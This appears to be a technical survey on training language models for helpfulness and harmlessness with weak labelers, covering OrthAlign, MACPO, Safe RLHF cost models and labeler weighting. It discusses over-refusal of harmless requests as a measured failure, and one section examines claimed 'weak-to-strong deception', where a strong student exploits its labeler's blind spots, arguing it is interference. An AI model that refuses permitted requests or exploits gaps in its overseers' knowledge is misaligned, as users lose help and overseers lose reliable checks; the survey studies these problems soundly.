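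| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave more helpful replies and fewer needless refusals, but the replies were also less harmless. This pattern could arise solely because the methods differ in how strongly they favor helpfulness over harmlessness. Human raters judged preference vectors more favorably. On helpfulness, the method had a win rate of 77.5%, against 31.8% for Safe RLHF. On harmlessness, the two were close, with 52.2% for preference vectors and 55.0% for Safe RLHF.

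With weak labelers, the scale problem would probably return as differences in vector length, since a more consistent labeler may change the model more. The subtraction wouldn't remove a labeler's bias either, because it cancels only the changes that both copies share. If the labeler favors refusals, the ordinary copy learns to favor them and the reversed copy learns to avoid them, so subtracting one from the other strengthens the bias.

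### Orthogonal updates

OrthAlign trains on the goals one after the other and prevents the second round from overwriting the first:

1. Train on harmlessness, and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Split that change into independent directions by singular value decomposition, which also says how much each direction contributes.
3. Find the largest set of low-contribution directions that the model can give up while keeping most of its reward on the harmlessness data. By default, it keeps at least two thirds.
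4. Train on helpfulness, but project every update onto those directions.

If $\hat U$ holds the free directions, the permitted update is

$$\Delta W = \hat U \hat U^{\top}\, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{help}}$$

In a model with two parameters where harmlessness training used only the first, the projection changes a helpfulness update of (−3, 4) to (0, 4). This removes the −3, which would have undone part of the harmlessness training. An update of (3, 4) also becomes (0, 4), so the method blocks changes along protected directions even when they would help.

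Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 this way, first on 10,000 harmlessness examples and then on helpfulness data from HelpSteer2. The trained model gave safe replies to 93.8% of harmful requests and had a helpfulness win rate of 65.7%. With plain DPO in the same order, the safe-reply rate was 71.2% and the win rate was about 60%. Adding the projection to MODPO raised the safe-reply rate from 48.5% to 79.3% and the win rate from 68.0% to 71.0%.

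The order of training and the number of free directions set the balance. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the results were:

| Training of Llama 3 | Safe replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only, DPO | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only, DPO | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.7% | 61.9% |

Reversing the order lowered helpfulness by nine points and raised harmlessness by less than five. That is a real change of balance, although Lin and colleagues describe the method as robust to order because the averages of the two columns are close. Freeing more directions also had little benefit. Going from 12 to 26 directions lowered safe replies from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% from 14 onward.

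AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and ordinary instructions rarely provoke refusals, so these tests would miss most over-refusal. This gap matters more with a weak labeler. If the harmlessness labeler teaches the student to refuse anything about chemistry, OrthAlign can keep the helpfulness labels from correcting that behavior.

### Labelers of unequal quality

In practice one labeler will make fewer errors than the other. This affects the scale of the reward models' scores as well as their accuracy, because random labeling errors shrink the gaps between scores. If a labeler reverses a random fifth of its choices, a two-point gap shrinks to about one point. So the double spread in the worked example could exist just because the helpfulness labeler is noisier.

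Standardizing the scores would roughly undo this. That is the right correction with plenty of data, but with little data it also magnifies the estimation errors of the noisier model. The spread of the scores also doesn't reveal systematic error. A labeler that confidently marks every mention of chemicals as harmful produces widely spaced scores, which give it more influence.

Noise added to the scores after fitting widens their spread, which is the opposite of what noise in the labels does. Ichihara and colleagues gave a simulated learner three rewards based on the same underlying values, with added noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. Under ordinary GRPO, the noisiest reward dominated, and the learner learned slowly or not at all from the other two. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the related point that multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by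 $c^2$ without separating good replies from bad ones any better.

Lowering a poor labeler's weight makes that weight reflect both how much the goal matters and how far to trust the labeler. If the harmlessness labeler is poor, lowering its weight makes the student more compliant, including on requests where that labeler is right. Down-weighting only its unreliable judgments avoids part of this problem. A safer procedure is to fix the scale first, then choose the weight by measuring R and S of the finished student on a small set of gold-labeled requests.

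### A weak harmlessness labeler and gold helpfulness data

None of the tests of MODPO, preference vectors and OrthAlign used a labeler weaker than the student. Their labels came from people, GPT-4 or existing reward models. Only one experiment here, in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), combined weak labels for one goal with separate labels for the other, and it did so by simply adding two losses.

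Yang and colleagues took CAI-Harmless, the harmlessness dataset from the earlier experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, and used 4,000 pairs each for gold training, weak labeling and testing. They compared three conditions:

- With no conflict, the student learned only from the weak harmlessness labels.
- With explicit conflict, it learned from the same labels, but whenever it ranked a pair wrongly, an extra loss with a weight of 0.5 pushed it further toward the harmful reply.
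- With implicit conflict, it learned from the weak harmlessness labels plus 4,000 gold helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF.

The third condition is the realistic one. Its loss in reward modeling was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\text{CE}(p_s, p_w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{helpful}}\big[\text{CE}(p_s, 1)\big]$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for matching probabilities, and $p_s$ and $p_w$ are the probabilities that the student and labeler give to the reply preferred by the gold labels. The scale problem is present here too. If the labeler gives a reply 0.7, its label stops pushing once the student's score gap reaches 0.85. A gold label of 1 never stops pushing.

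For reward models, Yang and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, as labelers and students. For assistants, they added Mistral 7B and trained with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. They also tested Llama 3 8B and 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They then looked at lost pairs, the test pairs that the student ranked correctly without conflict and wrongly with it. A model "knows" a pair if, after training on gold labels, it gives the correct reply a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is

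$$\frac{\text{lost pairs that the strong model knows and the weak one does not}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

In reward modeling, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as labeler. Scores rose as students got stronger and fell as labelers got stronger. Assistants showed the same pattern, although they received only verdicts rather than probabilities. Changing the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85 barely changed the pattern, but halving the weight of the explicit conflict lowered the scores.

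The score is a share of the losses, so 0.5 could mean five pairs of ten or 500 of 1,000. It also ignores pairs that the student newly got right. In most reward-modeling tests, students still ranked harmlessness pairs better than their labelers did, sometimes even with a conflict. Yang and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness, so the experiment can't show what the student gained in exchange or what balance it learned.

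Three remedies had mixed results. Keeping only correct, confident labels did not lower the scores, and weighting labels by confidence helped little. In the third remedy, the labeler trained a medium-sized model, which then labeled data for the student. This raised accuracy and lowered the scores, though not to zero.

### Deception or interference

Yang and colleagues suggest that the strong student perceives what its labeler doesn't know and sacrifices harmlessness there. A simpler explanation needs no such perception. Suppose that helpfulness training pushes every harmlessness judgment one point toward the harmful reply:

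| Probability that the student gives to the safer reply | Labeler was confident | Labeler was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| After weak harmlessness labels | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| After the push | 0.77 | 0.29 |

The same push reverses only the second judgment, because an uncertain labeler had left the student close to 50%. The paper's example, a question about stealing electricity from a utility company, looks similar. The labeler gave the safer reply 0.43, and a Mistral model trained on gold labels gave it 0.99. The student gave it 0.53 after learning from the weak labels alone and 0.30 after helpfulness data was added.

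Interference can also explain why stronger students score higher. If the losses fall where the labeler is unsure, the deception score is roughly the share of those pairs that the strong model knows, and a better model knows more of them. Yang and colleagues object that the score grew faster than the number of such pairs. But suppose that the labeler doesn't know 40% of the test pairs and that all losses fall evenly among them. If the strong model knows a quarter of these, they make up 10% of the test and the score is 0.25. If it knows half, they make up 20% and the score is 0.50. The score rises by 25 points and the group by only ten. (A faster rise in proportional terms would be harder to explain this way.)

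The experiment also lacks a baseline for variation between training runs. Each result comes from one run, and retraining the same student with a different random seed would also change some close judgments. This would produce a positive score even without a conflict.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) sets a stricter standard for deceit, requiring an intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. A preference for false answers is evidence of deceit only if the advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference. In the paper's example, a trading model has used inside information. Denying the trade protects its gains, but confessing to a trade it never made gains it nothing, so a preference for only the first lie is some evidence of deceit.

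Yang and colleagues' experiment has no comparable test. The labeler finished labeling before the student began training, and it never inspected the student's answers. The student got no reward for an error on a test pair, whether or not the labeler could have spotted it. In the explicit condition, the experimenters supplied the reward for harmful judgments. A better test would match pairs on the student's confidence before the conflict, then check whether the student still loses more of the pairs the labeler doesn't know. If it doesn't, interference is enough to explain the losses.

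Other work uses "deception" more loosely. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioral deception from strategic deception, which requires a goal. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes weak-to-strong deception as overfitting to noisy labels. "Interference" is a better term than "deception" for what Yang and colleagues measured.

Similar errors occur without any added conflict. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and measured the share of the student's errors that were confident ones on pairs where the labeler was unsure. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across eight combinations of dataset and training method. It was highest where the student's confidence varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That correlation is partly built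 into the measure, because a student whose confidence always stays near 50% cannot be confidently wrong.

Whatever the student's motives, a developer who uses the same weak labeler to check the student will tend to miss these errors, because they fall on pairs that the labeler judges badly. To find them, the developer needs gold labels on the requests that are hardest for the labeler.

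## Choosing and weighting several weak labelers

A developer who doubts one labeler can add others. They may all judge the same goal, either helpfulness or harmlessness, or each may weigh both. A new labeler helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the existing labelers' mistakes.

Suppose two cautious labelers each have R = 0.70 and S = 0.95. The developer can label a request "refuse" only when both labelers refuse it, or whenever either does:

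| Labelers' errors | Rule for "refuse" | R | S | K | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Both or either | 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.79 | 2.10 |
| Unrelated | Both | 0.91 | 0.90 | 4.54 | −0.09 |
| Unrelated | Either | 0.49 | 0.998 | 5.95 | 6.03 |

If the labelers' errors are unrelated, discrimination improves under both rules, but the labels can be neutral or extremely cautious depending on the rule. Such labelers would disagree on 42% of harmless requests. An extra labeler that makes the same errors as the first adds nothing, and the two would never disagree, so perfect agreement can mean that the extra labeler is redundant.

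### Averaging labels and dividing requests

The simplest way to use several labelers is to average them. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes this as a baseline, in which the student's loss is a weighted sum of its losses against each labeler:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{label}_i)$$

With soft labels and weights that sum to 1, this is the same as training on the weighted average label. If three labelers give refusal probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, equal weights produce a label of 0.67.

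Combining labelers can improve accuracy on factual questions. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen student gained 2 to 3.2 percentage points on three question-answering datasets when an ensemble replaced a single labeler. On questions harder than those used in training, the gains were 1.2 to 2.4 points. The ensemble alone did about as well as the student, so part of the benefit came from better labels. Those questions have correct answers, so the gains are weak evidence about the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

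A developer can also assign each teacher its own kind of request. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) does this to repair a Llama 2 model that had lost much of its safety training while learning to write database queries. The original model serves as the safety teacher and the damaged model as the task teacher. Neither teacher is weaker than the student, so this is indirect evidence about weak labelers.

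| Training | Successful attacks | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged model, no repair | 62.7% | 0.603 |
| Safety and task teachers | 20.1% | 0.607 |
| Safety teacher only | 23.0% | 0.563 |

Removing the task teacher barely changed safety but reduced task skill somewhat, so each teacher mainly affected its own goal. However, database queries rarely resemble harmful requests, so the task score would not reveal over-refusal.

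### MACPO

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, tested several weak labelers on helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their labelers, which they call teachers, write replies instead of comparing them. The three teachers are Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the student is Llama 2 70B. The name stands for multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, and the method works as follows:

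1. Train each teacher on gold replies for half of the data. Train the student on a teacher's replies to the prompts in the other half.
2. Make a "negative" copy of each model by training the teachers on bad replies and the student on a negative teacher's replies. These copies never change afterwards.
3. For each prompt, have all three teachers write a reply. Keep the one that the student finds least surprising.
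4. Pair this reply with a bad one from the student's negative copy, and train the student on the pair with DPO plus a small term for imitating the good reply.
5. Train each teacher in the same way, with the updated student's reply as the good one and its own negative copy's reply as the bad one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

Lyu and colleagues take the bad replies from the student's own negative copy because they expect a model to learn most from avoiding mistakes it would naturally make. Using the teachers' bad replies instead gave much lower scores. Freezing the teachers after step 1 also lowered the student's scores.

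A separate reward model scored the finished students from 0 to 100. The table also includes a version in which step 3 picks a teacher's reply at random:

| Data | Plain training on weak replies | Three rounds, random reply | Three rounds, least surprising reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 38.30 | 67.89 | 69.81 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 58.49 | 62.49 | 70.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.44 | 63.12 | 63.49 |

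Choosing the least surprising reply accounted for about two thirds of the gain in harmlessness, but nearly all of the gain in helpfulness came from the rest of the method, such as the bad replies and the repeated rounds.

Using several teachers also made the method more stable. With one teacher, the student's scores began to fall after the second round on all three datasets, while with three they kept rising through the third round, though by less than a point. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of good replies.

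The first two rows of the table describe different students. Lyu and colleagues sampled 10,000 training examples from each part of HH-RLHF and ran a separate experiment on each. The student trained and tested on helpfulness scored 69.81, and the one trained and tested on harmlessness scored 70.25. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the teachers first trained on gold replies that annotators had both preferred and marked as safe, but their student has only one overall score. MACPO therefore improved results on each goal, but they do not show that any student balanced the two better.

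### Selection by the student's own probabilities

MACPO measures surprise by perplexity. For a reply with $n$ tokens, where the student gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

In a sample of 100 replies to helpfulness questions, teachers whose replies had lower perplexity also had higher reward. Among the teachers, Llama 3 had the lowest perplexity (11.87) and the highest reward (42.94), and Llama 2 had the highest perplexity (12.00) and the lowest reward (42.31). These differences are tiny, though, and the student's own replies don't fit the pattern, since they had the lowest perplexity of all (9.80) and the lowest reward (37.96). Low perplexity may help pick out good teacher replies, but it partly measures how much a reply sounds like the student.

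This could reinforce the student's lean. If one teacher refuses the household chemicals question and another answers it in a similar style, a cautious student will tend to assign the refusal a higher probability and learn from it. The student's replies then become training data for the teachers, which may make them more cautious too. Later rounds would then include fewer replies that could correct the student's caution.

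Selecting the reply with the lowest perplexity could favor refusals even when the student is more likely to answer, because stock refusals are so predictable. Suppose the student starts a refusal with a probability of 10% and gives each of the refusal's other nine tokens a probability of 90%. It starts an informative answer with a probability of 90% and gives each of the answer's other 79 tokens a probability of 30%. The refusal's perplexity is 1.4 and the answer's is 3.3, so MACPO would select the refusal.

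The large effect of selection on the harmlessness score has two possible explanations. The student may have screened out harmful replies, or it may have selected more refusals, which tend to score well on this kind of data. One published example favors the first explanation. When asked for the most hurtful thing to say to someone, the MACPO student explained the damage such language does, while the plainly trained student supplied an insult. Measuring R and S after each round, with selection and with random choice, would distinguish the two explanations.

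Lang and colleagues let the student decide when to replace a weak label with its own. They acknowledge a similar risk, that the student's estimate of what it knows may not be fully reliable in future systems.

### A labeler's value to a particular student

Li and Cai ask how much weight each labeler should get if the goal is a good student, not accurate labels. They assume squared loss and a linear learner, such as a model that trains only its last layer. For such a learner, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per labeler and mixing their predictions. If the weights $w$ add up to 1, the student's average squared error is

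$$E(w) = B + w^\top \Gamma\, w - 2\,c^\top w$$

$B$ is the error the student would have with correct labels. $\Gamma$ describes the labelers' errors after the student's learning rule has filtered them. Its diagonal entries give the average squared error the student inherits from each labeler, and the other entries measure how much two labelers' inherited errors overlap. The vector $c$ measures how much the inherited errors offset the student's own. For example, a student that halves every number it learns does best with labels twice as large as the truth. For a student that finds the best fit among the functions it can represent, $c$ is zero.

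With a single labeler and a truth that the student can represent, this reduces to the earlier misfit–gain identity. With several labelers, it shows why weighting them by accuracy can go wrong. In this invented example, the two labelers' errors are unrelated and $c$ is zero:

| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error that the student inherits | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Squared error that the student filters out | 9.9 | 0.1 |
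| Labeler's total squared error | 10 | 1 |
| Weight that makes the labels most accurate | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Weight that makes the student most accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Labeler A might make many scattered mistakes, while labeler B leans mildly but consistently toward caution. The weights that make the labels most accurate leave the student with an inherited error of 0.74, compared with 0.25 for equal weights and 0.09 for the weights that minimize this error. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these errors has no upper limit. But the absolute loss is limited when no weight is negative, because the student can't inherit more error than it would from the worst labeler alone.

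A student's gain over its labeler is also a poor basis for choosing labelers, because the student that gains the most can still be worse than another labeler's student. For example, if one labeler has an error of 9 and its student 4, while another labeler has an error of 1.25 and its student 0.25, the first student gains more (5 points against 1) but is much worse. Measures of this gain, including PGR, only describe what happened in an experiment.

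Training for reward models and assistants usually uses other losses and updates the whole network, so these results may not carry over exactly. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one simulated ensemble, the rank correlation between labelers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. It is still unknown whether real labelers resemble the structured case.

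### Two worlds that unlabeled data cannot tell apart

The best weights depend on the truth, which the developer doesn't know. More unlabeled requests don't help, as Li and Cai show by extending the earlier example of two possible truths to two labelers.

Each request has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The feature $u$ might stand for whether the request mentions chemicals. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The labelers assign the harm scores

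$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

so the students trained on them predict $s_1 = 2u + z$ and $s_2 = -2u + z$. In one world, the true score is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$. In the other, it is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$. Everything that the developer can observe without gold labels is the same in both worlds, including the requests, the weak labels and the students' predictions.

If labeler 1 gets weight $t$ and labeler 2 gets $1-t$, the student's error is $2 + (4t - \tfrac{5}{2})^2$ in the first world and $2 + (4t - \tfrac{3}{2})^2$ in the second. The best weights are therefore (5/8, 3/8) in the first world and (3/8, 5/8) in the second. Using the wrong pair raises the error from 2 to 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without gold labels can guarantee a lower expected error across the two.

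The reason is visible when one compares two students, $s$ and $s'$:

$$\text{error}(s) - \text{error}(s') = \overline{s^2} - \overline{s'^2} - 2\,\overline{f\,(s - s')}$$

The bars denote averages over requests, and $f$ is the true score. Unlabeled requests are enough to compute the first two averages, but the last requires knowing $f$. Knowing exactly how the developer trained the labelers narrows the possibilities but does not always determine the best weights. Li and Cai construct two correctly trained labelers with equal errors, for which the best nonnegative weights are (1, 0) in one possible world and (0, 1) in the other.

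### Setting weights with a few clean labels

Only a little information is missing, so a small set of gold labels can supply it. For two labelers, the best weight on labeler 1 is

$$t = \frac{\overline{f\,(s_1 - s_2)} - \overline{s_2\,(s_1 - s_2)}}{\overline{(s_1 - s_2)^2}}$$

A developer can train one student per labeler, calculate the second and third averages on unlabeled requests, and use the gold labels only for the first average. In the example, the first average is 2 in one world and −2 in the other, so the formula gives (2 + 8)/16 = 5/8 or (−2 + 8)/16 = 3/8.

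Each further labeler adds at most one unknown average. With $m$ labelers, $n$ randomly drawn gold labels and plenty of unlabeled data, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{(m-1)\,V}{n}$$

where $V$ is an upper limit on the average squared gold label for any request. With three labelers and a $V$ of 1, 100 gold labels keep the expected extra error to 0.02 or less. The number of features that the student uses does not enter the formula.

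Random sampling can miss the requests that matter most for the balance. If borderline questions about chemicals make up 1% of requests, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Li and Cai analyze such rare cases, but only with random samples. A developer could deliberately label more borderline requests and correct for their larger share when calculating the averages.

Squared error also penalizes too much caution and too much compliance equally, so the weights that minimize it may not produce the preferred R and S. Deciding how much helpfulness matters relative to harmlessness is separate from deciding how far to trust each labeler. The developer should keep some gold labels out of the weighting to test the finished student fairly.

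### Agreement between labelers as evidence

Subtracting one labeler's score from another's cancels any error they share. Suppose two labelers both overstate the harm of every request by one point. Each also makes a second one-point error, which varies in direction from request to request and is always opposite to the other labeler's. Their scores differ by two points on every request, whether the shared overstatement is zero, one or five points.

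Averaging the two labelers' labels doesn't help a student that already filters out scattered errors. Averaging cancels those errors and lowers the squared error of the labels from 2 to 1, but the student's own error is 1 whether it learns from either labeler or both.

With 25 exact gold labels, the developer could estimate either labeler's average overstatement with a standard error of only 0.2 points, which is enough to detect the shared one-point error. Reweighting these two labelers can't remove that error, because any weights that add up to 1 leave it at one point. The developer would have to correct the scores directly or find a labeler without the bias.

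If the developer adds an unbiased labeler, it will often disagree with the two cautious ones. A method that infers reliability from agreement could give the least weight to the only labeler that can correct the others. Agreement is better evidence of reliability when the labelers' errors are unrelated. Li and Cai show that if at least three labelers meet a version of this condition that takes the student's filtering into account, unlabeled data determine everything needed for the weights except one number. But the developer cannot verify the condition from unlabeled data.

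Tests of real models suggest that it often fails. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

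where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Many of these mistakes pointed the same way. On the items that every judge got wrong, about half of the errors were false verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. A shared lean toward refusal would have the same effect on safety labels.

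Using judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli found a similar result on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by a standard agreement-based method did not change the panel's accuracy. These figures combine all of RewardBench's categories, so they do not show how much the judges share errors about refusals.

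A labeler should also differ from the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict. Across 12 pairs of labelers and students and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they were less similar to their labelers, probably because a different labeler knows things the student does not. The finding is a correlation and concerns accuracy, so a labeler that differs from the student mainly by being more cautious might only pass on its caution.

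Similarity also affects how a labeler judges the student's own replies. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same test. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which could make it harder to find labelers whose errors differ.

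## Constraining training with a weak model of harm

A weighted sum of rewards fixes how much helpfulness it takes to offset a given amount of harm. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and let training find that trade-off. Training enforces the limit using a cost model, which scores how harmful each response is. If a weak labeler supplied the cost model's training labels, the labeler's errors affect how much harm the limit actually allows.

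### Safe RLHF's cost model

*Safe RLHF*, the 2023 project from Peking University, brought this approach to language models. Annotators marked each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $C$ with the loss

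$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_a) - C(y_b)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_a C(y_a)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_b C(y_b)\big)\big]$$

$y_a$ is the more harmful response of the pair and $y_b$ the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The sign terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if the annotators had also compared each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe.

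Comparisons alone can't show whether a response is acceptable, and the sign terms supply that information. For an unsafe response with a cost of 2 and a safe one with a cost of −1, the comparison term is 0.05 and the sign terms total 0.44. If both costs rise by 0.5, the comparison term stays the same but the sign terms rise to 0.55, so the loss penalizes the shift.

### The limit and its multiplier

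Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so Safe RLHF limits the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ makes the limit stricter when it is positive. To solve this problem, the method introduces a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm:

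$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first trains the assistant to score well on $R - \lambda C$. The second raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under. The method therefore behaves like a weighted sum whose weight changes until the assistant meets the limit.

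Doubling every cost changes the balance under a weighted sum, but not which assistants meet a limit of zero. A constraint is instead sensitive to adding a constant to every cost, which moves the limit but makes no difference to a weighted sum. A developer who constrains training therefore needs a cost model with its zero in the right place.

### Results from 2023

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected new responses, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also added prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful responses. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

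Human judges also preferred the final model to Alpaca-7B on both goals. Its Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

The researchers compared Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The most extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. Labeling helpfulness and safety separately also increased agreement among annotators, who agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

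The evaluation prompts mostly concerned safety, so these results provide little evidence about R, the share of harmless requests that a model answers. People supplied the labels, so the project did not test weak supervision.

### How cost-model errors move the limit

Suppose every harmful response has a cost of 2, every safe one has a cost of −1, and the average may not exceed 0. If a share $p$ of responses is harmful, the average is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, so up to a third of responses can be harmful. The next table shows how errors change this maximum share. The last column assumes that half of all requests are harmful and that only harmful requests can lead to harmful responses.

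| Cost model | Harmful responses allowed | Lowest S allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 33% | 33% |
| Adds 0.5 to every cost | 17% | 67% |
| Scores a fifth of harmful responses as safe | 42% | 17% |
| The same, but half of the student's harmful responses are the missed kind | 67% | 0% |
| Scores a tenth of safe responses as harmful | 26% | 48% |

In the third row, the average cost of a harmful response falls to 1.4, because 80% of them cost 2 and the rest cost −1. The limit becomes $2.4p - 1 \le 0$. In the fourth row, the student learns to give the missed kind of response more often. Once half of its harmful responses are of that kind, it can answer every harmful request without breaking the limit. If two thirds of them were, the limit would allow every response to be harmful.

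False alarms work differently, because the student can avoid them by refusing. Suppose an answer about storing bleach scores four points higher on helpfulness than a refusal. With accurate costs, both replies cost −1, so the answer scores higher overall for any multiplier $\lambda$. If the cost model wrongly gives the answer a cost of 2, three points above the refusal's, the refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 4/3. False alarms also raise the average cost, which raises $\lambda$ and favors refusals more strongly wherever the cost model predicts harm.

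Misses and false alarms partly cancel. The cost model from the third round of *Safe RLHF* classified 85.9% of responses correctly. If it erred equally often on safe and harmful responses, about 27% of responses in this example could be harmful, instead of 33%.

The mix of requests matters even with a perfect cost model. If only one request in ten is harmful, the student can comply with all of them and keep the average cost at −0.7, because its safe answers to ordinary requests offset the harmful ones.

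### Telling four kinds of error apart

These errors leave different traces, which a developer can look for by comparing learned costs with gold ones:

| Error | Effect on the student | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | More caution or more compliance on every topic | Learned and gold costs differ by the same amount everywhere; lean changes and K barely does |
| Random noise | Little change in the average limit, but a weaker signal about which responses are harmful | Errors go both ways and average out; K improves less, and results vary between cost models trained on different samples of labels |
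| Topic-specific blind spot | Too much compliance on a topic where the model misses harm, or too many refusals where it gives false alarms | S or R is low on that topic and much closer to normal on others |
| Error exposed by optimization | Growing use of harmful responses that the cost model misses | The error is small on the starting model's responses and grows during training, while the learned cost stays within the limit |

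Random label errors change the limit less than one might expect. If the costs are log odds that a response is unsafe, flipping a random 20% of the safety labels moves a cost of 2 to 0.99 and a cost of −1 to −0.57. Because both costs move toward zero, the permitted share of harmful responses rises only from 33% to 37%.

A weak labeler that leans toward refusal would mainly cause constant bias and false alarms on particular topics. A developer can correct the constant bias by changing $d$, but correcting the false alarms requires better labels on those topics, since loosening the limit for everything would also let through more real harm.

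### The nearest experiment with corrupted harm labels

No published experiment seems to have deliberately weakened a cost model, constrained training with it and measured the effect on R and S. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reduced the harm severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to two classes, kept 5% of them clean and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip varied between responses, so the errors resemble those of a labeler with blind spots more than uniform noise.

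Their method first estimates two numbers for each response. One is the chance $\mu$ that a true label of 1 became a 0, and the other is the chance $\nu$ that a 0 became a 1. The clean labels make this estimate possible. The method then corrects the training loss. For a response with an observed label of 1, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1) - \mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

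where $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for the two possible labels. If the estimated chances are right, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average.

Accounting for the variation between responses improved the scores considerably. Scores from a model trained directly on the corrupted labels explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels. Correcting for a single overall flip rate raised this to 69%, and estimating the rates for each response raised it to 80%.

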